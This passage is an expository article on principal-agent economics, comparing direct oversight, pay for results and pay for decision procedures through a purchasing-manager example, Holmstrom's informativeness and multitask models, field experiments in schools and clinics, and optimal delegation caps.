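# Rewarding good decision procedures instead of controlling each decision

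## What can be rewarded: the choice, the result or the procedure

Rewarding decision procedures means paying, promoting or retaining someone for how they make decisions on which another person depends. Two more familiar ways to manage someone else's decisions are to approve each choice before it takes effect and to pay according to its results. Economists and organisation theorists have written about such arrangements since at least the 1970s, mostly about employers and employees, though the same questions arise between patients and doctors or voters and officials.

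In economic theory, the principal sets the rewards, and the agent makes the decisions and responds to the rewards. The agent may be a person, a firm or a program. *Control* (Eisenhardt, 1985), a study of how shops pay their sales staff, quotes the economist Stephen Ross, who says an agency relationship exists when an agent acts for a principal in some domain of decision problems.

For example, suppose a manufacturer's owner employs a purchasing manager. The owner is the principal and the manager is the agent. For each order of parts, the manager chooses one of several suppliers. His *decision procedure* is how he gets from information to that choice: which suppliers he asks for a price, whether he looks up their delivery records, how he weighs price against reliability, and what rule he uses to pick. The *result* is whether the parts then arrive on time and fit, which depends partly on the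 supplier he chose and partly on luck.

Real purchasing departments work much like this. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes one in which 22 employees, three of them managers, bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The purchasing officers followed a simple procedure. For each item, an officer sent a description to three or four manufacturers and asked for quotes. He added what he knew of each supplier's honesty, reliability and past performance, then ordered from one of them.

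The owner can focus on the choice, the result or the procedure. Under *direct oversight* she controls the choice itself: she makes, approves or can overturn each order. She can instead reward the result, say with a bonus for every delivery that arrives on time. Or she can reward the procedure, and pay the manager for collecting quotes and checking records, whichever supplier he chooses. Much of the literature recognises only two categories. Eisenhardt, for instance, contrasts control based on behaviour with control based on outcomes, and "behaviour" includes both what the manager chose and how he chose it. Separating the two is useful because an owner who can judge how a manager chooses may not know which supplier is the right one.

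### Why a good procedure can end badly

Suppose the manager collects four quotes, checks the records and orders from a firm with ten years of punctual deliveries. The firm's factory then burns down, and production stops for a month. A manager at a rival company orders from his cousin without asking anyone else, and the parts are perfect. Eisenhardt notes that outcomes can be good despite poor effort, or poor despite good effort, because competitors, governments and the weather also affect them.

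Decision analysts regard it as elementary that a decision, like a bet, should be judged by its stakes and odds rather than by how it turns out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) begins by quoting a passage in which the psychologist Ward Edwards wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet". The National Academies' *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2026), part of a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, illustrates the point with poker. The correct play is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that probability is only 51%, so a player who does everything right may still lose almost half the time. Poker players use "resulting" as a critical term for judging a play by how the hand came out.

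Baron and Hershey reason that information that arrives only after a decision could not have informed any advice given beforehand, and that only a clairvoyant could use it to decide better. This is the argument for judging the manager on the information available when he chose. No document he could have consulted mentioned the fire. If the owner cuts his pay for it, she punishes him for bad luck and gives him nothing to do differently on the next order.

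A fair account of what was available to a manager includes what he could have found out with reasonable effort. If the owner judged only on what the manager knew, the owner would have to excuse a manager who missed that a supplier is always late because he never opened the delivery records. This is one reason to count the search for information as part of the procedure.

Herbert Simon gave the distinction between good choices and good procedures its usual names. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals under given conditions and constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. He held that for some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a large number of cities, a best answer exists but no one can compute it, so a theory of rationality for them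 has to be a theory of good methods.

Results are still evidence of how good a decision was. People rely on them too heavily, a tendency called outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey found in a small group of students and which *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) tested again with 692 participants. But Baron and Hershey also described two situations in which a result should count. In the first, the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. If the owner cannot tell whether the manager had heard that a supplier was close to bankruptcy, the supplier's collapse makes it somewhat more likely that he had. When the result is the only information available, a bad one is reasonable first evidence of a bad decision, and they give space-shuttle accidents as their example. The second situation is a run of similar decisions, whose accumulated results begin to show the odds.

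### How much results reveal

How long must the run be? Suppose the careful procedure, with quotes and records, succeeds in 70% of orders, and a careless one, calling the first supplier in the book, succeeds in 60%. The owner cannot see which procedure her manager uses, and initially she thinks the two are equally likely.

If one order succeeds, the probability that the manager is careful becomes, by Bayes' rule, 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.60), or about 54%. If it fails, the probability becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40), or about 43%. Either way she learns little, and a careless manager would earn a bonus for a single success 60% of the time. Ten orders do not help much. If she pays the bonus for seven or more successes out of ten, a careless manager still has a 38% chance of getting it, and a careful one has a 35% chance of missing it.

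For a more reliable verdict she can treat the question as a statistical test. She presumes that the manager is careless and looks for enough successes to reject the presumption. She accepts a 5% risk of taking a careless manager for a careful one (the one-sided error), and she wants an 80% chance of recognising a careful manager if she has one (the power of the test). NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the formula for the number of cases N:

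N ≥ ( [ z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ] / δ )²

In this formula p₀ is the presumed success rate, p₁ is the rate she hopes to detect, and δ is the gap between them. The two z values come from the normal distribution and stand for the error (1.645 for 5%) and the power (0.842 for 80%). With the numbers of the example:

N ≥ ( [ 1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30) ] / 0.10 )² ≈ 142

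So she needs about 140 orders. With 142, the manager passes if roughly 95 or more succeed. If she instead presumes the manager is careful and looks for proof of carelessness, 136 orders are enough. NIST reports a correction for successes coming in whole numbers, which raises 142 to 152.

The size of the gap matters far more, because the formula squares it. If the careful procedure succeeded in 80% of cases, 33 orders would be enough, but at 65% the owner would need more than 580. Even with a ten-point gap, the careful manager can expect about 14 more good deliveries than the careless one over 142 orders, so the owner loses money to carelessness long before she has enough evidence from deliveries to act on it.

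How long it takes to accumulate 142 decisions depends on the job. In the department that Ouchi described, the 19 staff below managerial level handled on average more than 5,000 items each in a year. If every item were a separate decision with its own visible result, one officer would produce 142 results within two weeks. A manager who signs ten large supply contracts a year would need fourteen years. The calculation also assumes that orders succeed or fail independently of one another, so twenty deliveries delayed by the same dock strike should not be counted as twenty pieces of evidence.

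A single folder from the manager's files may show more about how he handled that order than a year of deliveries would, if the folder holds four dated quotes and a note on each supplier's record and he did not make it up afterwards.

### What the principal has to know

Each approach requires different knowledge. Under direct oversight, the owner has to know the right choice in each case, or at least recognise a wrong one, so she may have to repeat much of the manager's work. Competing bids can reduce this work. In Ouchi's department they established a fair price, so the supervisor could check each decision against the simple criterion of lowest cost. Where only one or two firms could make a part, the bids were much less informative, and Ouchi notes that those contracts needed more detailed evaluation and closer surveillance of the purchasing staff. Approval also takes time. *The Allocation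 of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in which officials with more autonomy over purchases paid lower prices, especially where their monitor tended to delay approvals.

An owner who pays for results doesn't need to know much about suppliers, but she does need to measure the result while it still matters, which can be hard. Late deliveries are easy to count, but the effects of slightly inferior steel may not show for years. Eisenhardt gives the example of plant managers, whose results include morale and product quality as well as units shipped, though the first two cost much more to measure. The owner must also either wait for many cases or let luck affect the manager's pay, and a manager who dislikes risk will typically want extra pay for bearing it.

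To reward the procedure, the owner has to know what a good procedure looks like and be able to see whether the manager followed it. This can be the least demanding of the three options, because one standard covers many cases. The owner can apply the rule "get three quotes and check the delivery record" to bolts, bearings and packaging without knowing which firm makes the best bearing. Similarly, Simon observed that, apart from catalogues of openings, the advice in chess books consists of procedural rules for detecting the important features of a position and selecting plausible moves to examine. A teacher can recognise a player who thinks well even though nobody could write down the best move for every position.

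The same reasoning appeals to people who supervise work whose output is hard to measure. In the essay *Process Orientation*, a manager at the company Wave points out that specifying a piece of software's quality precisely enough to pay for it takes about as much work as writing the software. He instead asks staff to record their decisions, then reads these logs and tries to work out what he would have done in the same situation. The essay is one manager's account of his own practice, not a test of it, but it shows what kind of evidence a procedure can leave.

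The advantage disappears when nobody knows which procedure is best. In *Organizational Control: Two Functions*, a study of employees at five levels of hierarchy, Ouchi and Maguire found that managers control behaviour where they know which means lead to which ends, and so can give appropriate instructions. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters knows how business works in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions there, monitors what the project manager does and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It doesn't know how business works in Armenia, so it could see whether the manager there was busy but not whether he was doing the right things. It therefore leaves the decisions to him and ties his pay to the project's profit. In Eisenhardt's data on 54 shops, the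 form of pay likewise depended strongly on how far the employer could spell out the task in advance.

The advantage also disappears when the owner cannot observe the procedure. A purchasing manager does some of his most important work on the telephone or in his head, and he can write a tidy justification after he has made up his mind. Often observing the procedure is expensive rather than impossible. Eisenhardt says that an owner can buy information about behaviour through accounting systems, reports and extra layers of management. The owner then has to compare the cost of that information with the cost of paying for results.

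An owner who rewards only procedure still has to look at results to find out whether the procedure deserves a reward. *Process Orientation* stresses that a process that does not produce good outcomes is not a good process. If she can tell from the files which procedure each buyer follows, she can pool the orders of all her buyers and compare the procedures instead of the people. When she knows neither success rate beforehand, the usual two-sample test needs about 280 orders under each procedure, at the same error and power as before. Ten buyers, five on each procedure, would reach that number after 56 orders each, well before she could judge any one of them.

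An owner can put this into practice in several ways. She can tie part of the manager's pay to evidence of how he decided, such as the quotes on file. She can delegate within limits, letting him choose freely from options she fixed in advance, such as any supplier below a certain price. She can judge many decisions together by setting a requirement for the whole year's orders, for instance a cap on how often he may use the most expensive supplier. She might also approve a rule for choosing suppliers before the orders arise, and then hold him to it. She can use scoring rules to pay him for honest forecasts of how each supplier would perform, or decision markets to get such forecasts from the prices at which traders bet on each option. Finally, she can review his decisions afterwards and ask him to account for how he made them, whatever the result.

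## Paying for the procedure or paying for the result

An owner who ties part of her purchasing manager's pay to the quotes on file has to decide how much the quotes should count relative to the deliveries. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how pay and other terms affect what people do, this is a question about evidence. The manager would rather take less care, and the owner cannot see how much he takes. Economists call this moral hazard. She has to infer his care from what she can see.

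### When a signal belongs in the contract

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when a second source of evidence is worth using. In his model, an agent working for a principal privately chooses an action a, such as how much care to take. The action and luck produce a result x, measured in money. Both parties can observe x and a signal y, such as a supervisor's report. They agree in advance on a contract that bases pay either on x alone or on both x and y. Holmstrom proved that using both x and y can make the principal and the agent better off if and only if y contains information about the action that x does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

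The condition has an exact form. The signal adds nothing when the joint probability of result and signal splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The action appears only in the second factor, and the signal only in the first. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic. Someone who knows the delivery date learns nothing more about the manager's care from a second copy of the delivery note or from a coin toss. Basing pay on the coin toss would only add risk.

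The same reasoning determines how pay should vary with the evidence. For a principal who does not mind risk, Holmstrom's condition for the best contract becomes

1 / U′(s) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, y; a) / f(x, y; a)

Here s is the agent's pay, U′(s) is the extra satisfaction he gets from a little more money, and λ and μ are positive constants. The last fraction measures how much more likely the evidence would become if he worked slightly harder. Pay rises with this fraction, which is positive for evidence of care and negative for evidence of neglect. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a natural disaster destroys a crop. The fraction is zero because no amount of work would have saved the harvest, so the farm workers should lose no more than ordinary risk sharing requires. The same applies to the fire at the supplier's factory. Holmstrom also describes a repairman who earns more when a machine fails because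 of a component outside his control than because of one he maintains.

Holmstrom's proof shows that even a very noisy signal, such as a supervisor's impression from an occasional glance at the work, is worth using if it costs nothing to collect. The agent dislikes the risk of being paid on such impressions, but when pay depends on them only slightly, the added risk is negligible next to the added incentive.

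The theorem does not establish how much the extra information is worth, and reading files takes time. The owner can save time by checking a random selection, or only the files of orders that went badly, and Holmstrom shows that these partial checks still provide useful information. If a check reveals exactly what the agent did and the penalty can be severe, a tiny chance of a check is enough. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists believe the informativeness principle is the most robust result on moral hazard, and several have judged chief executives' pay by looking for informative signals that the contracts leave out.

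### How much a record can save

The gain can be large. The manager in the earlier example succeeds in 70% of orders with his careful procedure and 60% with his careless one. Suppose the careful procedure takes extra time and trouble that he values at 1 per order, and he is interested only in his average earnings. Suppose also that the owner cannot fine him, so the least she can pay for an order is 0.

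If she pays a bonus b for each success, a careful manager earns 0.7b − 1 on average and a careless one earns 0.6b. Care is worth his while only if

0.7b − 1 ≥ 0.6b, so b ≥ 10

A careful manager earns this bonus on 70% of orders, so the owner expects to pay 7 per order, of which only 1 compensates the manager for his trouble. The bonus has to be large because care raises the chance of success by only ten percentage points, and most of the time the owner pays it for a delivery that would have gone well anyway.

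Now suppose the manager keeps a *procedure record*, the file of quotes and notes on each order. The file looks good with probability 0.9 after careful work and 0.2 after careless work. A bonus on the file has to satisfy 0.9b − 1 ≥ 0.2b, which gives 1.43, and the expected payment is 0.9 × 1.43, or 1.29. In both schemes the expected payment equals

c / (1 − q/p)

where c is the cost of care, p is the probability of the bonus for a careful manager and q is the probability for a careless one. The size of the bill therefore depends on how well the evidence separates the two kinds of work. A good file is 4.5 times as likely from a careful manager as from a careless one, whereas a good delivery is less than 1.2 times as likely.

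The owner can lower the expected payment slightly by paying the bonus only when the file and the delivery are both good. If file quality and delivery success are independent for a given level of care, a careful manager passes both tests with probability 0.63 and a careless one with probability 0.12. The bonus becomes 1.96 and the expected payment 1.24. The informativeness principle predicts a saving, though here it is only 0.05. The same probabilities help interpret mixed evidence. A careful manager is about 3.4 times as likely as a careless one to have a good file and a failed delivery, while a careless manager is about 7 times as likely as a careful one to have a bad file and a successful delivery.

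These savings depend on the rule against fines. If the owner could charge the manager 6 for each failure and pay him 4 for each success, a careful manager would earn 1 on average and a careless one nothing. She would then pay only the cost of care, without opening any files. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring generally brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk, so Holmstrom assumes an agent who dislikes it. Few people would accept a job in which a fire at someone else's factory costs them six times the cost of their care. Either a limit on fines or a dislike of risk is enough to make the record valuable.

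### When the manager can fake the record

A careless manager may be able to write up quotes he never collected. Suppose faking them costs him 0.3 and a faked file, like a real one, looks good with probability 0.9. With a bonus b on the file alone, the careful manager earns 0.9b − 1 and the faker earns 0.9b − 0.3. The faker earns 0.7 more whatever the bonus is, so no bonus on the file alone can induce care.

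A bonus that requires both a good file and a good delivery still works. The careful manager earns 0.63b − 1, and the faker, whose orders succeed 60% of the time, earns 0.54b − 0.3. Being careful earns at least as much as faking if b is at least 0.7 / 0.09, or 7.78. At that minimum, the expected payment to the careful manager is 0.63 × 7.78, or 4.90.

| Bonus paid for | Smallest bonus that induces care | Expected payment per order | Worth paying if a good delivery is worth more than |
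|---|---|---|---|
| A good delivery | 10 | 7.00 | 70 |
| A good file, faking impossible | 1.43 | 1.29 | 12.9 |
| Both, faking impossible | 1.96 | 1.24 | 12.4 |
| A good file, faking costs 0.3 | none | – | – |
| Both, faking costs 0.3 | 7.78 | 4.90 | 49 |

The last column follows from the ten extra points of success that care produces. It leaves out the cost of reading the files, which the owner has to add.

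A file that the manager can fake still saves the owner money because faking takes effort. Carelessness saves him 0.7 instead of 1, and the owner's expected payment falls in the same proportion, from 7 to 4.90. Each 0.1 she adds to the cost of faking, for instance by having suppliers send their quotes straight to her, saves her another 0.7 per order. This continues until faking costs about 0.82, when the manager becomes more tempted to be careless and leave the file to chance than to fake it.

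The owner also has to decide how strict to be about files that look bad, and here fairness to individuals can conflict with good incentives. Suppose she believes that 95% of her managers are careful. One careful file in ten looks bad, so a file that looks bad still has about a 70% chance of coming from a careful manager. To make as few mistakes as possible about who deserves the bonus, she should pay it to every manager, even when the file looks bad. Managers who foresee this have no reason to take care.

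Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, prove that the conflict between judging agents accurately and getting them to make the effort remains even when the principal announces her rule beforehand and keeps to it. In their model, she pays a fixed reward whenever a signal exceeds a threshold, and agents differ in how burdensome they find the effort. The threshold that gets the most agents to work lies where the signal is equally likely whether or not the agent worked, and it stays there however many agents work. The threshold that produces the fewest errors depends on how many agents work, and the two can coincide only if exactly half do. The owner should therefore set the standard for the file by how well it separates careful from careless work, and should not relax it because she trusts her staff.

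### When the file covers only some of the work

The manager in these calculations decides only whether to take care. In practice he collects quotes, which are easy to count, but he also telephones former customers, visits factories and thinks about what he has heard, and these are not easy to count. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks, in which firms also use many instruments other than money.

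Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, provided the central model. The agent divides his effort among several tasks, and the principal can pay only for those that she can measure. Take two tasks, of which she can measure the first. If the agent does some of both, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how quickly the agent's cost of effort rises, and C₁₂ describes how much more burdensome one task becomes with work on the other. The denominator contains r, the agent's dislike of risk, and σ₁², the noise in the measurement. It reduces the rate because noisy measurement makes the agent's pay risky.

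The new effect is in the numerator. Suppose each extra hour on quotes takes half an hour from calls and visits, so C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. Suppose also that an hour of calls is worth twice as much to the owner as an hour of quotes. Then the numerator is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the best rate of pay for quotes is zero, however accurately she can count them. If calls were worth even more, she would gain by discouraging quotes. If collecting quotes instead made the calls easier, C₁₂ would be negative, and she should pay more for quotes than the standard theory recommends.

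In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a manager on a fixed salary still works, because they assume that people like working up to a point. Up to that point he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he is willing to divide it as the owner prefers. Even a small payment for one task gives him a reason to favour that task instead. Their example is a contractor renovating a house. The owner could easily reward him for finishing on time, but she also wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which can't be measured for a contract. If the job is worthless without these, and effort on one aspect fully replaces effort on another, the best contract is a fixed price with no reward for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why penalties for delay are common in commercial construction, where standardised work makes quality easier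 to specify and check, but surprisingly rare in home remodelling.

Critics of paying teachers according to pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well, none of which the tests measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation*, which covers all academics in Germany, finds that performance pay at universities attracted more productive researchers and raised the quantity of research by 14 to 18%, but did not increase output of the highest quality. The study attributes this to differences in how individual academics responded, so it is weaker evidence that each of them traded quality for quantity.

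Paying for a procedure can cause this problem whenever the file records only the steps that can be counted. A bonus for getting four quotes may produce four quotes from firms the manager never intended to use. Paying for results helps because a late delivery reflects a neglected phone call as much as a missing quote. But it helps only to the extent that the owner measures everything she cares about. A bonus for punctual deliveries would draw the manager's attention away from the quality of the steel.

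The owner can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal with two agents should give the most easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and pay stronger incentives to the first. In the purchasing department, a clerk could earn a fee for each valid quote while a salaried buyer assesses the suppliers. The owner can also forbid activities that compete for the manager's time, such as private business during office hours, which raises his effort on the unmeasured work without tying his pay to it.

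### When the agent knows more than the principal

The manager may know things about suppliers that the owner never will. The model behind Prendergast's example of the construction company in Canada and Armenia shows how valuable that knowledge must be before an employer should pay for results.

The agent in the model can work on one of several activities. He knows how valuable each would be today, while the principal knows only how valuable each is on average. She can monitor his effort cheaply or measure the result at a higher cost. If she pays for effort and lets him choose, he picks the activity he enjoys. So when she pays for effort, she assigns him the activity that looks best to her, and his knowledge goes unused. If she pays for results, he picks the most valuable activity.

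Suppose two activities look equally good to her, and their actual values are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ. The better one is expected to be worth σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than the mean. If we ignore the small pleasure the agent takes in his favourite activity, paying for results is better when 0.56σ exceeds the extra cost of measuring them. If that cost is 1, σ has to be above 1.77. With three activities, the best is expected to be worth about 0.85σ more than the mean, and the threshold falls to 1.18. Paying for results therefore becomes more attractive as uncertainty and the number of the agent's options increase.

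This prediction contradicts the older theory, in which employers should rely less on results when they are noisy. The evidence Prendergast collected mostly favours him. Of eleven studies of executives, three found weaker incentives in riskier firms, three found stronger ones and five found no clear relation. All three studies of sharecroppers found that they kept a larger share of the crop where returns were more variable. Of five studies of franchising, three found that firms franchised more in riskier settings, and two found no clear relation. A later test, *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, reports that workers in riskier settings have more authority, and that evidence for the older trade-off between risk and incentives becomes stronger after allowing for this. We would expect this if both effects are real and earlier studies missed the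 trade-off because they did not allow for delegation.

Prendergast points to an important exception. The manager in Armenia might doctor the accounts to keep a project he benefits from alive. If unfamiliar surroundings make the right action harder to identify but also make results easier to manipulate, the case for paying on results can disappear.

Unlike the inputs in this model, a decision procedure leaves the manager free to use what he knows. But once the file is complete, he loses nothing by giving the order to a friend, so he needs some stake in the result to use his knowledge. The bonus that requires both a good file and a good delivery gives him that stake, which is a second reason for it, besides faking. Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model of agents who know more than their principals about the consequences of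 their actions. Pay based on inputs exposes the agent to the least risk, but only pay based on output encourages him to use his knowledge efficiently, so it is generally best to combine them.

### When the agent does what the owner expects

Looking at more evidence does no harm to an owner who has committed herself to a pay formula. Duke University's *Information in moral hazard* (2025), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's principle, gives the usual reason: she can always ignore an extra signal, so its value is never negative. This reasoning can fail when the manager is working for his reputation, because an employer who has seen something can hardly avoid forming an opinion from it.

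Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes information about the consequences of an agent's action from information about the action itself. When the action is visible, an agent who wants to appear able may ignore useful private information and do what people expect an able agent to do. The principal then gets worse decisions and finds it harder to tell who is able.

A small example shows how this can happen. The usual supplier is the better choice for 70% of orders, and a newcomer is better for the other 30%. An able manager's inquiries always identify the better supplier, and a weak manager's do so 60% of the time. Half of all managers are able, and neither the owner nor the manager himself knows which kind he is. A manager who follows his inquiries is right on average in 80% of orders. When they favour the newcomer, the newcomer is better 63% of the time, so he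 should choose it.

Now suppose the owner sees the manager's choice but not how it turned out. She knows that able managers pick the newcomer in 30% of orders, and weak ones, who make more mistakes, in 46%. Her estimate of the chance that he is able therefore falls from 50% to 39% if he picks the newcomer and rises to 56% if he picks the usual supplier. A manager who wants a promotion will choose the usual supplier whatever his inquiries suggest. He will be right in only 70% of orders, and she will learn nothing about him, because able and weak managers will behave identically. If she had seen only whether the order turned out well, he would have had a strong incentive to follow his inquiries.

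Prat identifies conditions under which a principal gains by committing not to observe the agent's action. He also finds that observing the action and observing its consequences can complement each other, so not observing the action isn't always the remedy. In the example, the harm disappears if the owner sees both the choice and the result before she forms her opinion. A record of inquiries is safer than a record of choices as long as she checks how the manager looked for information and doesn't penalize him for unexpected findings. The problem could return if she insisted on the sources that a competent buyer would normally consult, because a manager with a useful but unusual source would then have a reason not to use it.

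### Field experiments on paying for inputs and outputs

Researchers have compared the two kinds of pay in schools and clinics, usually calling them input and output incentives. Only some of the inputs are steps in a decision procedure. A pupil who reads a book makes an effort but doesn't follow any particular method of deciding. A doctor who examines a patient before treating her is gathering information for a decision, but one who gives a prescribed drug is carrying out someone else's choice. The experiments therefore test payment for prescribed conduct more directly than payment for good decision-making.

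Roland Fryer randomly assigned more than 200 schools in three American cities to offer students payments or not, and reported the trials in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011). In Dallas, second-graders earned $2 for each book they read if they passed a short computer quiz on it. In New York, students earned money for their scores on ten tests during the year, up to $25 a test for fourth-graders and $50 for seventh-graders. In Chicago, ninth-graders earned money every five weeks for their grades in five courses, from $20 for a C to $50 for an A, but received half of it only when they graduated.

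In a 2010 working paper, Fryer concluded that paying for inputs raised achievement and paying for outputs did not. He was much more cautious in the published article. The average effect on achievement was statistically indistinguishable from zero in each of the three cities, including Dallas, where the children earned money for an input. Only English-speaking pupils in Dallas improved significantly. Fryer adds that the trials were too small to rule out gains that would have justified the cost. The trials therefore don't settle whether it is better to pay for inputs or outputs.

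He attributes the weak response to output pay to pupils not knowing how to produce a better score. The pupils in New York were excited about the money, but when researchers asked how they could earn more of it, they talked about ways of taking tests, such as reading the questions more carefully, and did not mention studying harder or asking a teacher for help. Here the people paying knew more than the people being paid about what leads to success, the reverse of Prendergast's Armenian project. This suggests paying for results only when the people being paid know how to improve them.

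In *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (2012), Fryer, Devi and Holden report on two trials, covering 84 schools in Houston and Washington, that illustrate the multitask problem. The Houston scheme paid pupils, parents and teachers for a single input, progress through a list of mathematics objectives. Mathematics scores rose, but scores in reading, science and social studies fell. In Washington, pupils earned money for several inputs, including attendance, behaviour and homework, and their scores in both reading and mathematics rose. The trials also differed in who received the money, so they do not isolate the effect of paying for more inputs. However, the losses in Houston are what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict if subjects compete for pupils' attention.

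*Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (2021), by Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, compares the two approaches most directly, in maternity care in the Indian state of Karnataka. The researchers randomly offered private providers of obstetric care one of two contracts, or neither. One contract paid providers according to how closely they followed guidelines for care before, during and after birth (inputs). The other paid them according to how rarely mothers and babies suffered serious complications (outputs). The researchers measured inputs and outputs for both groups. Both contracts reduced postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), the main cause of maternal deaths worldwide, by similar amounts.

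The output contract paid providers substantially more. This resembles the bonus example, in which the owner pays more when her evidence is noisier, though the researchers' choice of payment formulas also affected the amount. Providers performed about equally well under the input contract whatever their qualifications, but those with advanced qualifications may have performed better than the rest under the output contract, as one would expect if they knew how to prevent complications in ways the guidelines did not include.

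## Delegating choices within limits

Bonuses for a good file or a good delivery require pay that varies with what the manager does or achieves, and an owner often cannot vary pay this way. A public body may have to pay its buyers by grade, and a company may be unable to write a contract that names the right payment for every order. The owner can still decide which options the manager may choose from without asking her. Economists call these permitted options the *delegation set*.

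Bengt Holmström posed the problem of choosing this set well in *On The Theory of Delegation*, and later writers often trace the subject to his doctoral thesis of 1977. The manager knows the circumstances of each order and the owner does not. His aims also differ slightly from hers, and she cannot pay him for particular choices. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) describes how the contracting problem then reduces to choosing a set of options. Suppose the owner asked the manager to report the circumstances and promised a certain choice for each report. He would send whichever report led to the choice he liked best, so she would get the same result by letting him pick from those choices directly.

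### Where to put the cap

Suppose the manager decides how much to spend on the quality of each part. Spending runs from 0, the least the owner would ever want to spend, to 1, the most. The owner's ideal amount for a particular order is θ. The manager knows θ, but the owner knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The manager would like to spend θ + b, because he hears the complaints when a part fails and the owner pays the bills. The difference b is his *bias*, which the owner knows.

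If he spends a, she loses (a − θ)² and he loses (a − θ − b)². Squaring makes large errors disproportionately more harmful than small ones. With full discretion, he spends θ + b on every order and she loses b² each time. If she fixes one amount for all orders, the best amount is 1/2, and she loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.0833.

Now suppose she sets a cap c. He spends what he likes while θ + b is below the cap, and spends c on all other orders. Her expected loss is

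L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1

which works out as

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

As the cap c rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is zero when c = 1 − b, so the best cap is 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3.

A simpler argument gives the same cap. When the manager spends exactly c, the owner can infer only that θ is above c − b. The average θ in that range is (1 + c − b)/2, and the best single amount for a group of orders is their average θ. Setting c equal to this average gives c = 1 − b. A floor on spending would not help, because the manager never wants to spend less than the owner does. Once b reaches 1/2, the cap is 1/2 and the manager spends exactly that on every order, so the owner has in effect fixed the amount herself.

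With a bias of 0.1 the best cap is 0.9. It lowers her loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087, which is not much. On 80% of orders he still overspends by 0.1. The cap becomes more valuable as the bias grows:

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with one fixed amount | Loss when she hears advice and decides | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
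| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

If the owner investigated every order until she knew θ, she could spend exactly the right amount and lose only the cost of investigating. With a bias of 0.1, investigating saves her 0.0087 per order compared with the cap. She should therefore investigate each order only if doing so costs less than 0.0087, which is her loss when spending is wrong by about 0.093. If her only alternative were one fixed amount for every order, investigating would be worth almost ten times as much to her.

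Many firms check only large orders. Suppose the manager may ask to exceed the cap of 0.9, and the owner then investigates and grants the right amount, θ. He will ask only when θ is above 0.9, because below that he can get closer to the amount he wants by staying within the cap. Each investigation saves her 0.0033 on average, whereas checking a routine order, on which he overspends by 0.1, would save her 0.01. With these numbers, firms that check only large orders are checking the ones where the manager's bias does the least harm.

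Real purchasing also involves suppliers, who know their own costs and have their own interests. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, study an organisation that buys through a division inclined to spend more than the organisation would like. The division knows how much the organisation would benefit from a purchase, and offers the supplier a menu of prices and quantities. The best rule is still a form of the cap, which lets the division offer whatever menu it prefers as long as the benefit is below a certain level. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation only has to set a maximum price for each quantity and can let the division negotiate below it.

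The owner may not know how biased her manager is. She could offer a choice between sets of limits, hoping that managers with different biases would choose differently. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, she should instead set the same cap for everyone if her utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that large errors hurt her disproportionately.

### Why advice is worse than discretion

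An owner who is reluctant to delegate could ask the manager how much to spend and then make the decision herself. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of such advice in 1982. If the owner believed whatever the manager told her, he would name a figure 0.1 too high. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would add more to compensate, and his precise figures would soon be uninformative.

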